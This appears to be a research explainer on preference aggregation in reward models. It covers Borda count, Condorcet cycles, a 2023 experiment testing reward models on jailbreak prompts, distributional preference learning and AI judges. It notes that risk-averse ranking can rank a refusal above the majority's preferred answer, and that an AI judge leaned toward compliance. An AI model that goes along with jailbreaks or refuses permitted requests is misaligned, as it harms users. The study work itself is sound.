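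The perfect fit comes from the way the data was collected. On the lock-picking question, 60% of raters would choose the full answer (A) as the best of three, and 40% would choose the answer with warnings (B). A would get the highest reward, although ordinary pairwise comparisons from the same raters put B first. Asking only for first choices changes the rule from Borda count to plurality.

Researchers have also constructed cycles to test new methods. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds four datasets of 216 to 363 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with AI ratings for several qualities. In one kind of example, X beats Y on honesty, Y beats Z on helpfulness, and Z beats X on honesty. The cycle appears because the criterion changes from pair to pair; on honesty alone, the order is Z, X, Y. These examples can test whether a model can represent a cycle, but they don't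 show how common cycles are, because the researchers selected them for being cyclic.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026), which studies 107 prompts with three raters each, comes closest to measuring a difference between rules. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one response. First and second place in the overall ranking swapped when the paper counted every response that a majority accepted instead of a single winner per prompt. The sample is small, and the paper compares a single-winner count with something close to approval voting, so the result doesn't show how often Borda count overrides a majority.

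Participants in PRISM's US sample would pick the most popular model only 45% of the time if they saw it alongside three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect a single model to satisfy everyone. But this doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner, because a model can beat every rival head to head without being most people's first choice among four.

Each Habermas Machine vote includes several people's rankings of the same statements, so anyone with the data could count how many votes contain a cycle and how often Borda count fails to select a Condorcet winner when one exists. The votes concern political and social questions, however, so the rates might not apply to ordinary chatbot answers.

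### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's data to test the effect of hidden context. In half the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the standard used for each choice, so the two standards act like two groups of raters with different preferences.

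At first, the models could predict from the prompt which standard applied, because most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent requests, while most in the other half tried to provoke harmful behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment mixes human and AI judgments, and the researchers set how often the standards conflict on a given kind of prompt.

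They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, as a reward model on each half and on the combination. They then tested it on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful response. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful:

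| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

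The standard model trained on the combined data gave the higher score to 47 of the 187 harmful responses, compared with 7 for the model trained on harmlessness data alone. But the harmlessness model's accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance, so developers couldn't simply use it instead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the 25.1% figure to Borda count, which can give a harmful response a high reward overall if it wins enough comparisons on helpfulness. The results fit that explanation but don't isolate the effect of the voting rule. Majority rule would tie whenever the two equally weighted standards conflicted, and the researchers didn't train a model with another voting rule for comparison.

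### Learning a distribution of scores

The last four models in the table use distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed to detect hidden context. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. The mean-and-variance version describes that range by a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). Training minimises

−log Φ((μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²)),

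where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This makes it likely that a score drawn for the preferred response y⁺ exceeds one drawn for the other response y⁻. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

The method needs only ordinary comparisons, with no record of the standard or the rater. A response with a wide range of scores is detectable because it loses to weak responses and beats strong ones unusually often. Suppose most responses have a standard deviation of 1. A typical response with mean 0 beats one with mean 2 about 8% of the time and one with mean −2 about 92% of the time. If its standard deviation were 3, those figures would be 26% and 74%.

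Risk aversion here means ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their score distribution instead of the mean. A very helpful but harmful response has a low 1st percentile because it scores high when judged on helpfulness and low when judged on harmlessness. In the categorical version, this cut the number of harmful responses preferred from 60 to 25 without reducing helpfulness accuracy. The mean-and-variance version improved less, preferring 38 harmful responses compared with the standard model's 47, a difference that could be chance in a test of this size.

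The lock-picking question shows that risk aversion is a choice of aggregation rule. The mean-and-variance model can match the raters' choices almost exactly, which no Bradley–Terry model can do. One such fit gives the full answer (A) a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 1. It gives the answer with warnings (B) a mean of 0.01 and the refusal (C) a mean of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. Ranking by the mean gives the majority ranking, A, B, C. Ranking by the 1st percentile gives B, C, A, which puts the refusal above the answer that 60% of raters like best. This caution may suit jailbreaks, but on other questions it would let a small minority block almost any answer.

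Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the fitted distributions to measure how much hidden context affects a dataset:

r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[s(y)²]).

The numerator is how much the mean scores vary between responses, and E[s(y)²] is the average variance within a single response's distribution. An r² of 1 means that the responses explain all the variation in scores, and lower values indicate more hidden context. In the lock-picking fit, r² is only about 0.04, because A's scores vary far more than the means do. The values for Anthropic's data were:

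| Training data | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions correctly detected more hidden context in the combined data. But they gave very different r² values for the same helpfulness data, so r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets using the same version of the method. r² also can't distinguish careless raters from raters with different values, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as hidden context too.

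Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested the mean-and-variance method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose labels all came from people. They measured how often a method rated a strongly disputed pair as more contentious than a pair without such a dispute, so guessing would score 50%. Bradley–Terry models scored 44% to 49%, so a small reward gap did not indicate disagreement. The 2023 method scored 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it predicted raters' choices less accurately, at 53% and 57%, compared with 65% to 68% for the Bradley–Terry models. A revised version, which also uses ties and the strength of each preference, scored 62% and 58% on detecting disputes without predicting choices less accurately. Detecting disagreement from the text of two responses is evidently difficult even with better labels.

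The jailbreak experiment used a small model and chatbot responses from 2023, so its percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates for current systems. The conflict it studied, between answering a request and avoiding harm, still arises whenever developers train on both standards.

### How much training still uses human comparisons?

The theorems about reward models matter most where developers train on choices that reflect conflicting preferences. Developers now also use AI feedback, written principles and rewards that a program can check, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes to a commercial chatbot. In June 2026, Halpern and colleagues still described comparisons as the typical data for reward models in standard RLHF, but their description doesn't show what share of any company's training depends on comparisons.

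Researchers at some companies have continued to collect human judgments. For Community Alignment, a Meta-led team paid raters $28 to $90 an hour and gathered more than 233,000 choices from 3,603 people. NVIDIA researchers worked on the study of disagreement in HelpSteer2, whose human ratings helped train the company's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward model. These projects don't show that the companies' newest chatbots depend on human judgments.

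The theorems largely do not apply to automatically checked rewards, because a program that tests whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct leaves no disagreement among raters to settle. The problem can return when developers combine that reward with one for style or safety, because they have to decide how much each should count.

AI feedback is a less clear-cut case. When developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to an AI judge's choices, the Borda theorem still applies, but the win rates describe the judge's choices instead of the human raters'. Disagreement among people can disappear before the reward model is trained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and on 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. Where people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the complying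 response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The study tested AI judges for evaluating chatbots, but a judge with the same tendencies would pass them on to any reward model trained on its choices.

Written principles can also involve aggregation. If developers pool comparisons made under separate principles, the principles act as voters and the theorems still apply. But if one AI judge reads all the principles and gives a single verdict, the theorems don't describe how it weighs them. Halpern and colleagues point out that a list of principles is itself a product of aggregation, and that someone must use discretion when the principles conflict. For the lock-picking question, whether users get warnings may then depend more on the people who write the principles and train the judge than on the rule that turns comparisons into rewards.
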